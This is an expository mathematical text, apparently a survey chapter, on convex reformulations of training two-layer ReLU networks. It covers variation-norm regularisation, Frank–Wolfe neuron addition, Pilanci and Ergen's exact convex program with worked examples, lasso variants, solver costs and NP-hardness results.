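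Among all functions that fit a set of points exactly, one with the lowest cost connects neighbouring points by straight lines. It is often not the only one. Take the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$. Any function through them has slope 0 somewhere between the first two and slope 2 somewhere between the last two, so it costs at least 2. Two different functions reach this minimum:

- $\max(0,x-1) + \max(0,x-2)$, which connects the points by straight lines;
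- $2\max(0,x-1.5)$, which needs only one neuron.

At $x = 1.5$ the first function equals 0.5 and the second equals 0. All their weighted averages are optimal too, as are smooth curves whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 2. Savarese and colleagues saw this when they trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on ten points. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but they computed different functions. Convexity guarantees that all these solutions are equally good on the training objective, but it doesn't determine which one a training algorithm reaches.

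The formula depends on leaving the thresholds unpenalised. Appending a constant 1 to the input and penalising all the weights changes the cost, and Savarese and colleagues warn that the results would be substantially different.

With several inputs, the formula involves the Radon transform, which medical scanners use to reconstruct images. The Radon transform $\mathcal R f(w,b)$ is the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane $w\cdot x = b$. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, show that for smooth functions of $d$ inputs the cost is, roughly,

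$$\int\!\!\int \big|\partial_b^{\,d+1}\, \mathcal R f(w,b)\big|\, db\, dw,$$

if the network also has a linear term without a penalty. With one input, the hyperplanes are single points and the formula reduces to $\int|f''|$. A function has finite cost if its derivatives up to order $d+1$ are all integrable, so the smoothness that guarantees a finite cost increases with the dimension.

A tent over an interval has cost 4 with one input, but Ongie and colleagues prove that with two or more inputs, a typical piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite cost. A ReLU neuron has a crease along an entire line or hyperplane, whereas the creases of a pyramid stop at its base. Ongie and colleagues also give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent at a small cost, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent at any finite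 cost.

### Adapting to low-dimensional structure

To compare the variation norm with a kernel method, suppose $\mu$ has a density $p$ relative to the uniform distribution $\tau$ on the sphere. The total variation is then $\int|p|\,d\tau$. Penalising $\int p^2\,d\tau$ instead gives a kernel method with a fixed kernel. Drawing the inner weights at random and training only the outer ones approximates this method.

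The two penalties give very different values for concentrated measures. If we spread a total weight of 1 evenly over a region of probability $\varepsilon$, the density there is $1/\varepsilon$. Then $\int|p|\,d\tau = 1$ for every $\varepsilon$, but $\int p^2\,d\tau = 1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as the region shrinks to a single neuron. Bach notes that a single neuron has variation norm at most 1 but generally lies outside the kernel's function space. Ongie and colleagues prove a related result, that no kernel gives the same norm as their cost.

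Concentrated measures help when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. Suppose the target does not change too abruptly and depends only on $s$ unknown linear combinations of the $d$ inputs. Bach proves that minimising the training loss on $n$ examples, under a suitable limit on the variation norm, gives an excess error of order $n^{-1/(s+3)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor and a factor of $\sqrt d$. For the kernel, his bound is of order $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ even when the target has this structure. With $d = 20$ and $s = 1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with the variation norm and about 8 million times as much with the kernel.

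Both are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves prove that the kernel method needs so much data. Bach supports the comparison with an example of a function that depends on a single direction and has many derivatives, yet is not in the kernel's function space. A more serious limitation is that these guarantees apply to the exact solution of the convex problem, and Bach knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that finds it.

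### Adding one neuron at a time

The natural algorithm builds the measure one neuron at a time. It is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set by repeatedly moving towards an extreme point of the set. Here the set contains all measures with $\|\mu\| \le \delta$, and its extreme points are single neurons with outer weight $\pm\delta$. For the squared loss, each step works as follows:

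1. Compute the errors $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ of the current network.
2. Find the unit vector $w$ that maximises $\big|\sum_i r_i \max(0, w\cdot x_i)\big|$.
3. Move part of the way from the current network to the one that contains only this neuron, with outer weight $\delta$ or $-\delta$ depending on the sign of the sum.

In the earlier example, the inputs are $-1$ and $1$, both targets are 1, there are no thresholds, and $\delta = 2$. The algorithm starts from zero, where the neurons $w = -1$ and $w = 1$ are equally good. If it takes $w = -1$, it moves towards the outputs $(2,0)$ and stops at the best point on the way, $(1,0)$. The errors are now $(0,1)$, so the next neuron is $w = 1$, with outputs $(0,2)$. The best point on the way there is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. A variant that readjusts all outer weights after each addition would reach $(1,1)$ at this second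 step.

After $T$ steps, the loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $1/T$, and the network has at most $T$ neurons. This is the same rate as in Barron's theorem, but these steps also construct the network. Step 2 also gives an upper bound on how far the loss is from the optimum.

Bengio and colleagues use a penalty instead of a limit, which gives a simple rule for when to stop adding neurons. Giving a new neuron a small outer weight $\varepsilon$ raises the penalty by $\lambda\varepsilon$ and lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon\,|\sum_i r_i h(x_i)|$, where $h$ is the neuron's output and $r_i$ is the current error on example $x_i$. If $|\sum_i r_i h(x_i)|$ is at most $\lambda$ for every possible neuron, adding one doesn't help. If the existing outer weights are also optimal, the network is globally optimal because the problem is convex. When neurons output $\pm1$, finding the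 next one means training a linear classifier on the examples weighted by these errors. This resembles boosting, which combines many simple classifiers trained one after another.

### The hard step

Step 2 is difficult because finding the best neuron is a non-convex problem, as we saw when evaluating the induced regulariser. For neurons that output $\pm1$, it means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard when the input dimension can grow. Bengio and colleagues give an exact method that takes about $n^3$ operations for two-dimensional inputs, and cite one that takes about $n^d\log n$ for $d$-dimensional inputs.

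Approximate answers are also hard to find. Bach draws on a theorem about data sets with two equally frequent classes. Telling those that some linear classifier separates almost perfectly from those on which every linear classifier does little better than guessing is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible sum, unless P = NP. For ReLU neurons, Bach turns the search into a geometric problem, computing the distance between two convex polytopes, but shows that it is just as hard. (One can also split the search into one convex problem per activation pattern, but there may be a great many patterns.)

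Convexity over measures therefore does not make training tractable. Because the problem is convex, a measure is globally optimal if no small change improves it, but the possible changes include adding any neuron on the sphere, and checking them all is hard. Bach tried several convex relaxations of this search, but none was tight enough to preserve the statistical guarantees. Drawing candidate neurons at random and fitting their outer weights with an $\ell_1$ penalty would in general require exponentially many candidates.

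These are worst-case results, and heuristics can do better on particular data. Bengio and colleagues replaced step 2 with standard ways of training a linear classifier, and found on a toy data set that this can end far from the optimum. When they also adjusted the inner weights of the existing neurons by gradient descent, the result was close to the global optimum. In the convex problem, this adjustment moves mass from one neuron to a nearby one. They could check how close the result was to the optimum only for two inputs, where the exact solution is available.

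### Cases where the search is easy

d'Aspremont and Pilanci (2020), in *Global Convergence of Frank Wolfe on One Hidden Layer Networks*, identify data for which step 2 is tractable. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. They use a condition by Ergen and Pilanci, who call $A$ spike-free if

$$\{\max(0, Au) : \|u\| \le 1\} = \{Au : \|u\|\le 1,\; Au \ge 0\}.$$

In other words, for every ReLU neuron, some linear function of no larger norm gives the same outputs on the training inputs. The right-hand set is convex, so finding the best neuron is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

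Whitened data with $n \le d$ meet the condition. Whitening is a linear transformation of the inputs that, when $n \le d$, makes the rows of $A$ orthogonal and of length 1. The vectors $Au$ then fill the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, and setting their negative entries to zero keeps them inside it. The best neuron with a positive outer weight has outputs proportional to the errors $r_i$, with negative errors replaced by zero.

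This case is narrow because a linear function can fit any targets exactly when the rows of $A$ are orthogonal, so the search is easy on data for which a neural network is hardly necessary. In experiments on whitened random data with 20 inputs, d'Aspremont and Pilanci found that the condition begins to fail soon after the number of examples exceeds 20. The convex version of step 2 then often returns zero, and the algorithm stalls. For larger data sets, they propose using a small random subset of the examples at each step, but this guarantees only limited accuracy.

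Changing the penalty removes the search. *Born Discrete, Made Smooth* (Benko, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes the network by a density $u$ over neurons and penalises a weighted integral of $u^2$ plus the integral of $|\nabla u|^2$. The problem then has a unique solution, found by solving a single linear system. Benko and colleagues see their formulation as a bridge between fixed-kernel training and feature learning. But the penalty is quadratic, so the solution depends linearly on the targets, as in regression with a fixed kernel. Concentrating the density on a single neuron would again make the penalty infinite, whereas Bach's adaptation result relies on that penalty being finite.

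## An exact convex program for two-layer ReLU networks

The convex problem over measures allows infinitely many neurons, and finding the best one to add is hard. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives a convex program for training two-layer ReLU networks that has finitely many variables and the same optimal value. Finitely many variables are enough because a ReLU neuron can be active on only finitely many subsets of the $n$ training inputs.

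### Activation patterns and cones

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. A neuron with inner weights $w$ is active at $x_k$ if $w \cdot x_k \ge 0$. We record its activation pattern in a diagonal matrix $D$ whose $k$th diagonal entry is 1 if the neuron is active at $x_k$ and 0 otherwise. Let $D_1, \ldots, D_P$ be all the distinct matrices $D$ that occur as $w$ varies.

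The weights compatible with pattern $i$ form the set

$$K_i = \{w : (2D_i - I)Xw \ge 0\}.$$

The diagonal entries of $2D_i - I$ are $1$ for active inputs and $-1$ for inactive ones, so the condition means that $w \cdot x_k \ge 0$ for each active input $x_k$ and $w \cdot x_k \le 0$ for each inactive one. These linear inequalities still hold when we add two solutions or multiply one by a nonnegative number, so $K_i$ is a convex cone. The ReLU is linear within this cone, where $\max(0, Xw) = D_iXw$.

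Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$. Three inputs have $2^3 = 8$ on-off combinations, but the first two inputs point in the same direction, so every neuron treats them alike. Writing $w = (a,b)$, we get four patterns:

| Active inputs | Cone |
|---|---|
| all three | $a + b \ge 0$, $a \ge 0$ |
| $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ | $a + b \ge 0$, $a \le 0$ |
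| $(1,0)$ only | $a + b \le 0$, $a \ge 0$ |
| none | $a + b \le 0$, $a \le 0$ |

The last pattern contributes nothing to the output, so we can ignore it. Adding thresholds creates more patterns. For example, a neuron with $w = (1,1)$ and threshold term $-5$ is active at $(3,3)$ but not at $(2,2)$.

### The theorem

Pilanci and Ergen write weight decay with a factor $\beta/2$ instead of the earlier $\beta$, which makes the convex program tidier. The training problem is then

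$$p^* = \min_{w_j,\alpha_j}\; \frac12\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j\max(0,Xw_j) - y\Big\|^2 + \frac\beta2\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|w_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2\big).$$

The convex program has two vectors for each pattern, $u_i$ for neurons with positive outer weights and $v_i$ for neurons with negative ones:

$$\min_{u_i,\,v_i\in K_i}\; \frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(u_i-v_i) - y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|u_i\|+\|v_i\|\big).$$

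The outputs are linear in the variables, the penalty is a sum of norms, and the constraints are linear inequalities, so the problem is convex.

To turn a solution into a network, we create one neuron for each nonzero vector:

$$u_i \;\mapsto\; w = \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{\|u_i\|}},\;\; \alpha = \sqrt{\|u_i\|}, \qquad\qquad v_i \;\mapsto\; w = \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v_i\|}},\;\; \alpha = -\sqrt{\|v_i\|}.$$

The critical width $m^*$ is the number of nonzero vectors in the solution. If there are several solutions, we take one with the fewest. Pilanci and Ergen prove that for every width $m \ge m^*$, the two problems have the same optimal value and the network built this way is globally optimal, with any spare neurons set to zero. The theorem also holds for other convex losses.

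The critical width is at most $n$. The earlier argument for removing neurons from an optimal measure also works here, because it only rescales the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, which keeps them in their cones.

### The proof by duality

The proof starts from the $\ell_1$ form of the problem. Balancing the two layers' weights, as in the previous section, gives

$$p^* = \min_{\|w_j\|\le1,\;\alpha_j}\; \frac12\Big\|\sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,Xw_j)-y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|.$$

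Next comes a lower bound. Take any vector $r$ of $n$ numbers such that

$$|r\cdot\max(0,Xw)|\le\beta \quad\text{for all } \|w\|\le1.$$

For a network with training outputs $F = \sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,Xw_j)$, this condition implies $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j| \ge r\cdot F$. Also, $\tfrac12\|F-y\|^2 \ge r\cdot(y-F)-\tfrac12\|r\|^2$, because the difference between the two sides is $\tfrac12\|F-y+r\|^2$. Adding the two inequalities shows that the network's objective is at least $r\cdot y-\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. The dual problem looks for the best such bound:

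$$d^* = \max_r\; r\cdot y-\tfrac12\|r\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |r\cdot\max(0,Xw)|\le\beta \;\text{ for all }\|w\|\le1.$$

Hence $d^*\le p^*$ at every width. The dual has $n$ variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each possible neuron. At the optimum, $r$ is the vector of errors $y-F$, and the constraints are the earlier test for whether adding any neuron would reduce the loss by more than its penalty.

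Activation patterns make the number of constraints finite. For pattern $i$, the largest value of $r\cdot\max(0,Xw)$ is the maximum of the linear function $r^\top D_iXw$ over a convex set, namely the part of $K_i$ in the unit ball. This small convex problem has a dual of its own:

$$\max_{w\in K_i,\;\|w\|\le1} r^\top D_iXw \;=\; \min_{a\ge0}\;\big\|X^\top D_i r + X^\top(2D_i-I)a\big\|.$$

The constraint for pattern $i$ therefore holds exactly when some non-negative vector $a$ makes the norm on the right at most $\beta$. Applying this condition to both $r$ and $-r$ leaves $2P$ constraints.

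We now take the dual again. Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, and we write each norm $\|c\|$ as the largest inner product $q\cdot c$ with a vector $q$ of length at most 1. The product $\lambda q$ becomes the new variable, $u_i$ or $v_i$. It must lie in $K_i$, since otherwise the maximum over $a\ge0$ would be infinite. Maximising over $r$ produces the squared loss, and the smallest allowed multiplier is $\lambda=\|u_i\|$ or $\|v_i\|$, which produces the penalty. The result is the convex program above. When $\beta>0$, $r=0$ and $a=0$ satisfy all the constraints strictly. This is Slater's condition, which guarantees that taking the dual of a convex problem leaves the optimal value unchanged, so the program's optimal value is $d^*$.

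It remains to show that some network attains $d^*$. Since $u_i$ lies in $K_i$, the neuron built from it has training outputs $D_iXu_i$, and its penalty is $\tfrac\beta2(\|u_i\|+\|u_i\|)=\beta\|u_i\|$. The same holds for $v_i$, apart from the sign of the outputs. The reconstructed network therefore has objective value $d^*$, so $p^*\le d^*$ when $m\ge m^*$. Since $d^*\le p^*$ as well, the duality gap is zero.

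### A shorter proof by merging neurons

There is also a proof without duality. Take any network and write $u=|\alpha_j|w_j$ for each neuron. By the same balancing argument, the neuron's penalty is at least $\beta\|u\|$. Suppose two neurons have the same pattern $i$ and outer weights of the same sign, and let $u$ and $u'$ be their vectors. The sum $u+u'$ is also in $K_i$, and

$$D_iXu+D_iXu'=D_iX(u+u'), \qquad \|u+u'\|\le\|u\|+\|u'\|.$$

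We can therefore replace the two neurons with one without changing the training outputs or raising the penalty. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) uses this fact to argue that repeating a pattern in the program has little effect. After all such mergers, at most one neuron is left for each pattern and sign, and the remaining neurons' vectors satisfy the constraints of the convex program. So the program's value is at most that of any network, and the reconstruction step shows that it is at least that of the best network.

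Merging also shows that $m^*$ is the smallest width at which the network attains the program's value. If a narrower network attained it, merging its neurons would give an optimal solution with fewer than $m^*$ nonzero vectors, contradicting the definition of $m^*$.

The two networks agree on the training inputs but can differ elsewhere. For example, the earlier functions $\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-2)$ and $2\max(0,x-1.5)$ both fit the same four points with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both neurons of the first function are compatible with the pattern that is active at 2 and 3, and merging them gives the second function.

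Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, also avoid duality and additionally show how to construct every globally optimal network from the solutions of the convex program.

### Two data points solved by hand

In a small example, the inputs are $-1$ and $1$, the targets are $1$ and $2$, the neurons have no thresholds, and $\beta=0.5$. A neuron with $w>0$ is active only at the input $1$, and one with $w<0$ only at $-1$. The cones for these two patterns are the non-negative and the non-positive numbers, respectively. (The zero neuron counts as active at both inputs, but the cone for that pattern contains only $w=0$.)

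Let $u_1,v_1\ge0$ belong to the first pattern and $u_2,v_2\le0$ to the second. The outputs are

$$f(1)=u_1-v_1, \qquad f(-1)=|u_2|-|v_2|.$$

If $u_1$ and $v_1$ were both positive, lowering them by the same amount would leave the output unchanged and reduce the penalty, so at most one of them is nonzero at the optimum. The same goes for $u_2$ and $v_2$. With $p=f(-1)$ and $q=f(1)$, the program becomes

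$$\min_{p,q}\;\tfrac12(p-1)^2+\tfrac12(q-2)^2+\tfrac12\big(|p|+|q|\big).$$

For positive $p$ and $q$, the derivatives are $p-0.5$ and $q-1.5$, so the solution is $p=0.5$ and $q=1.5$. The squared errors contribute $0.25$ and the penalty contributes $1$, for an optimal value of $1.25$.

The nonzero vectors are $u_1=1.5$ and $u_2=-0.5$, so $m^*=2$. The first neuron has both weights equal to $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$, and the second has inner weight $-\sqrt{0.5}\approx-0.71$ and outer weight $0.71$. Together they compute

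$$f(x)=0.5\max(0,-x)+1.5\max(0,x).$$

The dual shows that this is optimal. The errors are $r=(0.5,0.5)$, and a neuron of length 1 has outputs $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so $|r\cdot\max(0,Xw)|$ never exceeds $\beta=0.5$. The dual's lower bound is $r\cdot y-\tfrac12\|r\|^2=1.5-0.25=1.25$, which equals the value we found.

If a single neuron fits the input $1$, the best value is $\tfrac12+0.125+0.75=1.375$. If it fits the input $-1$ instead, the best value is $2.375$, and gradient descent can also get stuck there. With one neuron, the convex program therefore gives only a lower bound, which is $0.125$ below the true optimum.

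The critical width depends on the strength of the penalty. For $1\le\beta<2$, the solution is $p=0$ and $q=2-\beta$, so one neuron is enough. For $\beta\ge2$, the zero network is optimal. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) considers one-dimensional inputs with the same two patterns and proves that the convex program has a single solution.

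### A sparse mixture of linear models

In the three-point example, the program's predictions at the training inputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
f(2,2)&=(2,2)\cdot(u_1-v_1+u_2-v_2),\\
f(3,3)&=(3,3)\cdot(u_1-v_1+u_2-v_2),\\
f(1,0)&=(1,0)\cdot(u_1-v_1+u_3-v_3).
\end{aligned}$$

The linear model $u_1-v_1$ applies to all three points, $u_2-v_2$ only to the first two, and $u_3-v_3$ only to the last. Ergen and Pilanci therefore describe a trained two-layer ReLU network as a sparse mixture of linear models, each applied to a subset of the data.

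The sparsity comes from the penalty, a group lasso, which adds up the lengths of the vectors without squaring them. Each length has a kink at zero, so many whole vectors are usually zero at the optimum. The dual implies that $u_i$ can be nonzero only if some neuron with pattern $i$ attains the bound $r\cdot\max(0,Xw)=\beta$.

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes the patterns as a fixed dictionary whose coefficients the program optimises. Although the dictionary is fixed, the program is not a kernel method, since its penalty is not quadratic.

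The program also gives an explicit form of the induced regulariser, which Haeffele and Vidal's proof of its convexity did not provide. For two-layer ReLU networks that are wide enough,

$$\tilde R(F)=\min_{u_i,v_i\in K_i}\Big\{\beta\sum_i\big(\|u_i\|+\|v_i\|\big)\;:\;\sum_iD_iX(u_i-v_i)=F\Big\}.$$

This is itself a finite convex program. In the two-point example, it gives $\tilde R(p,q)=\beta(|p|+|q|)$. Pilanci and Ergen call $\tilde R/\beta$ the neural gauge and interpret it as the factor by which a convex set must be scaled for $F$ to lie on its boundary. The set is the convex hull of the outputs of all single neurons with $\|w\|\le1$ and outer weight $\pm1$.

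### The lasso in one dimension

With one-dimensional inputs, the program simplifies to an ordinary lasso if the thresholds are free of penalty and the network can add a free constant $c$ to its output. Zeger and Pilanci give the features

$$A^+_{ij}=\max(0,x_i-x_j), \qquad A^-_{ij}=\max(0,x_j-x_i),$$

which are the outputs of neurons whose kinks are at training inputs. The lasso is

$$\min_{z^+,\,z^-,\,c}\;\tfrac12\big\|A^+z^++A^-z^-+c\mathbf 1-y\big\|^2+\beta\big(\|z^+\|_1+\|z^-\|_1\big).$$

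It needs no list of patterns and no cone constraints. To see why kinks at the training inputs are enough, take a neuron $\max(0,x-t)$ whose kink lies between neighbouring inputs $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$, and write $t=sx_k+(1-s)x_{k+1}$ with $0\le s\le1$. At every training input,

$$\max(0,x-t)=s\max(0,x-x_k)+(1-s)\max(0,x-x_{k+1}).$$

The two replacement neurons have the same total outer weight as the original neuron, so the penalty doesn't change. If the kink lies to the left of all the data, the neuron equals $\max(0,x-x_1)$ plus a constant on the training inputs, where $x_1$ is the smallest input.

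Zeger and Pilanci's version omits the constant $c$, and without it the equivalence fails. Suppose the inputs are $0$ and $1$ and both targets are $1$. A neuron with inner weight $0$, outer weight $\varepsilon$ and threshold term $1/\varepsilon$ fits the data perfectly, and its penalty tends to zero as $\varepsilon \to 0$. The lasso without $c$ needs two separate features to fit the same data, and both add to its penalty.

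### Volumes as features in higher dimensions

Zeger and Pilanci also summarise a 2024 paper in which Pilanci extends the lasso to more dimensions. For two-dimensional inputs and no thresholds, the features are

$$A_{ij}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Vol}(\triangle(0,x_i,x_j))_+}{\|x_j\|}.$$

The numerator is twice the area of the triangle with corners $0$, $x_i$ and $x_j$ if they are in one rotational order, and zero if they are in the other. Dividing by the length of the base, which runs from $0$ to $x_j$, gives the height. The feature is therefore the distance from $x_i$ to the line through the origin and $x_j$ if $x_i$ is on one side of the line, and zero if it is on the other. In the three-point data, the line through $(1,0)$ is the horizontal axis, and the points $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ lie at distances 2 and 3 from it, which are also the outputs of the neuron $w=(0,1)$. With $d$ inputs, the triangle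 becomes a higher-dimensional solid spanned by $x_i$ and $d-1$ other training points, and the feature is the distance from $x_i$ to the hyperplane through the origin and the other $d-1$ points.

This lasso is exact if weight decay measures the inner weights by their $\ell_1$ norm. With the usual Euclidean norm, it gives only a nearly optimal network. The two-dimensional case shows why. The dual constraint limits the largest value of $r\cdot\max(0,Xw)$ over all $w$ of length at most 1. In the $\ell_1$ norm, these vectors fill a square. Along each side, the function is linear except where $w$ is perpendicular to a training input, so its maximum occurs at one of those points or at a corner. In the Euclidean norm, the vectors fill a disc, and the maximum can lie anywhere on the circle.

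The argument also shows that the dictionary needs features for both sides of each line, as well as the corners, which are neurons that depend on a single coordinate. Zeger and Pilanci's formula omits the corners. With a single training input, the formula's only triangle has zero area, so the lasso would have no usable features even though one neuron can fit the point.

### Networks with several outputs

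If the network has $C$ outputs, each neuron has a vector of $C$ outer weights, and each pattern gets a matrix of coefficients instead of two vectors. The penalty becomes a constrained version of the nuclear norm. Ergen and Pilanci define the penalty of a matrix $W$ as the smallest factor by which the convex hull of all matrices $ug^\top$ with nuclear norm at most 1 and $u\in K_i$ must be scaled to contain $W$. Without the requirement $u\in K_i$, this would be the ordinary nuclear norm. The solution is a mixture of low-rank linear models, because one neuron can contribute to several outputs.

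The constrained norm is difficult to handle in high dimensions, so Ergen and Pilanci also consider a penalty that squares the $\ell_1$ norm of each neuron's outer weights. The problem then splits into $C$ separate programs, one for each output, because sharing a neuron between outputs no longer reduces the penalty. For example, suppose a neuron with $\|w\|=1$ feeds two outputs with outer weights 1 and 1. After balancing, the ordinary weight decay penalty is $\sqrt2\,\beta$ for this neuron, compared with $2\beta$ for two separate neurons. The modified penalty is $2\beta$ in both cases.

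### Convex programs that are still hard

*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) handles several outputs without listing any patterns. For each neuron, it splits $Xw$ into its positive part $a=\max(0,Xw)$ and its negative part $b=\max(0,-Xw)$. Both vectors are non-negative and satisfy $a-b=Xw$ and $a\cdot b=0$. No other pair of vectors meets these conditions, so the conditions encode the ReLU exactly.

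We stack $a$, $b$, $w$ and the outer weights into one vector $\lambda_j$ of length $2n+d+C$ and form the matrix $\Lambda=\sum_j\lambda_j\lambda_j^\top$. Its entries include the network's outputs, which are sums of products of $a$ with the outer weights, and the sums of squared weights that make up the penalty. The outputs and the penalty are therefore linear in $\Lambda$, and so are the conditions that encode the ReLU. $\Lambda$ must also be positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), and its block for $a$ and $b$ must be completely positive, which means it is a sum of terms $zz^\top$ in which no $z$ has a negative entry.

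The resulting problem is convex, and its size doesn't depend on the width. The problem is exact for all widths above a threshold of at most $\max(2n+d+C,\;2n^2+n-1)$. With 106 examples of dimension 100 and one output, $\Lambda$ has 313 rows, whereas a list of activation patterns would be far too long to write out.

But solving this convex problem is NP-hard. Optimisation over completely positive matrices, or over their dual cone, the copositive matrices, can also express other NP-hard problems exactly, such as finding the chromatic number of a graph. To get a problem solvable in polynomial time, Prakhya and colleagues replace complete positivity with the weaker condition that the block is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. A heuristic step must then convert the solution of this relaxation into weights.

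An exact convex program can also describe networks too narrow for the earlier theorems. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives one for linear networks of any width, even though the functions that a narrow linear network can represent form a non-convex set.

Quadratic activation functions lead to an easier convex problem. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) describes an earlier result by Bartan and Pilanci for networks with inner weights of length 1 and an $\ell_1$ penalty on the outer weights. Training such a network is exactly equivalent to solving a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can do in polynomial time, and the network needs at most $2(d+1)$ neurons.

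### The original experiments

Pilanci and Ergen compared their program with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few examples at a time. On their smallest data set, with inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$ and targets $1,-1,1,1,-1$, they trained networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons ten times each. The networks had thresholds, and $\beta$ was $0.001$ according to Ergen and Pilanci. SGD got stuck at local minima when there were few neurons, and more runs reached the optimal value as the width increased.

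Even the narrowest of these networks has more neurons than there are data points, so it is above the critical width and could represent the optimum that SGD missed. The equality of optimal values does not explain why extra width helped SGD.

On a two-dimensional classification problem with 50 examples and 50 neurons, gradient descent reached an objective of 0.0032, compared with 0.0026 for the convex program. A version of the convex program that used only 50 random patterns reached 0.0028. Here too the network was wide enough for the theorem to apply.

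The experiment on images is harder to interpret. Pilanci and Ergen took 106 examples of dimension 100 from two classes of CIFAR-10 and trained networks with 12 neurons using the hinge loss. There were too many patterns to list, so they solved three reduced programs with different selections of patterns:

| Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0042 | 62.75% |
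| Patterns of the trained network, plus random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% |
| Patterns of the network at initialisation | 0.0032 | 60.15% |
| Patterns chosen by an adaptive heuristic | 0.0032 | 60.20% |

All three programs reached a lower objective than gradient descent, but only the first had better test accuracy. That program needed a trained network to supply some of its patterns. The programs may have used more than 12 neurons, since each pattern can contribute two, so some of their advantage could come from extra width rather than better optimisation.

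SGD did find the optimum in one experiment. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image, and had no ReLUs. On 387 CIFAR-10 images, all five runs converged to nearly the same objective value as the convex program (0.804 compared with 0.803) and learned almost the same filters.

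## What the convex programs cost to solve

The convex program for two-layer ReLU networks has two vectors of variables for every activation pattern, so its cost depends mainly on the number of patterns, $P$. If the $n$ training inputs span a space of dimension $r$ (the rank of $X$), Pilanci and Ergen bound $P$ by the sum

$$2\left[\binom{n-1}{0}+\binom{n-1}{1}+\cdots+\binom{n-1}{r-1}\right],$$

and this sum in turn by the simpler expression $2r\,(e(n-1)/r)^r$.

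The sum comes from classical geometry. Each input $x_k$ defines a hyperplane $w\cdot x_k=0$ in the space of inner weights, and the neurons active at $x_k$ lie on one side of it. The patterns correspond to the regions between the $n$ hyperplanes. (A few more patterns occur only on the boundaries of regions, but the program doesn't need them.) The sum is exact if every set of $r$ inputs is linearly independent. In the earlier example with inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$, it gives 6, but there are only 4 patterns because two of the inputs are parallel.

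The simpler bound is often far too high, but for all except the smallest ranks the sum is enormous too:

| Examples $n$ | Rank $r$ | Sum | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | $7\cdot10^6$ |
| 1,000 | 10 | $5\cdot10^{21}$ | $4\cdot10^{25}$ |
| 106 | 100 | $8\cdot10^{31}$ | $7\cdot10^{47}$ |

The last row has the size of Pilanci and Ergen's CIFAR-10 experiment, where nearly all $2^{106}$ on-off combinations can occur.

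The program has $2dP$ variables and $2nP$ linear inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen state that a standard interior-point solver needs at most

$$O\!\left(d^3r^3\left(\frac nr\right)^{3r}\right)$$

operations, which is roughly the cube of the number of variables. For fixed $r$ this is polynomial in $n$, and it doesn't depend on the number of neurons. The best earlier exact method, a brute-force search over the patterns of all $m$ neurons, takes on the order of $2^m n^{dm}$ steps. With 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten neurons, that is about $10^{63}$, whereas the convex program has 8,000 variables.

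But the polynomial has degree $3r$, so at $r=10$, doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Pilanci and Ergen point out that a convolutional network with $3\times3$ filters has $r=9$ however large the images are. Even so, 1,000 image patches with $r=9$ can have $5\cdot10^{19}$ patterns.

### What the hardness results cover

Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This seems to contradict a polynomial-time method for fixed input dimension. Their proof concerns deciding whether $k$ neurons can fit the data exactly, in networks with thresholds, one output, no weight decay and fewer neurons than data points.

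The proof encodes a logic problem in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. Four neurons can form a "levee", a long flat-topped ridge across the plane. Froese and Hertrich place groups of data points so that a levee can fit each group only if it runs in one of a few directions. Each direction stands for one choice in the logic problem. The network has too few neurons to fit the data in any other way, so a perfect fit exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

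This result does not apply to the convex program because the program is exact only above the critical width. With at least $n$ neurons, an exact fit always exists (unless the same input occurs with two different targets), and the decision problem becomes trivial.

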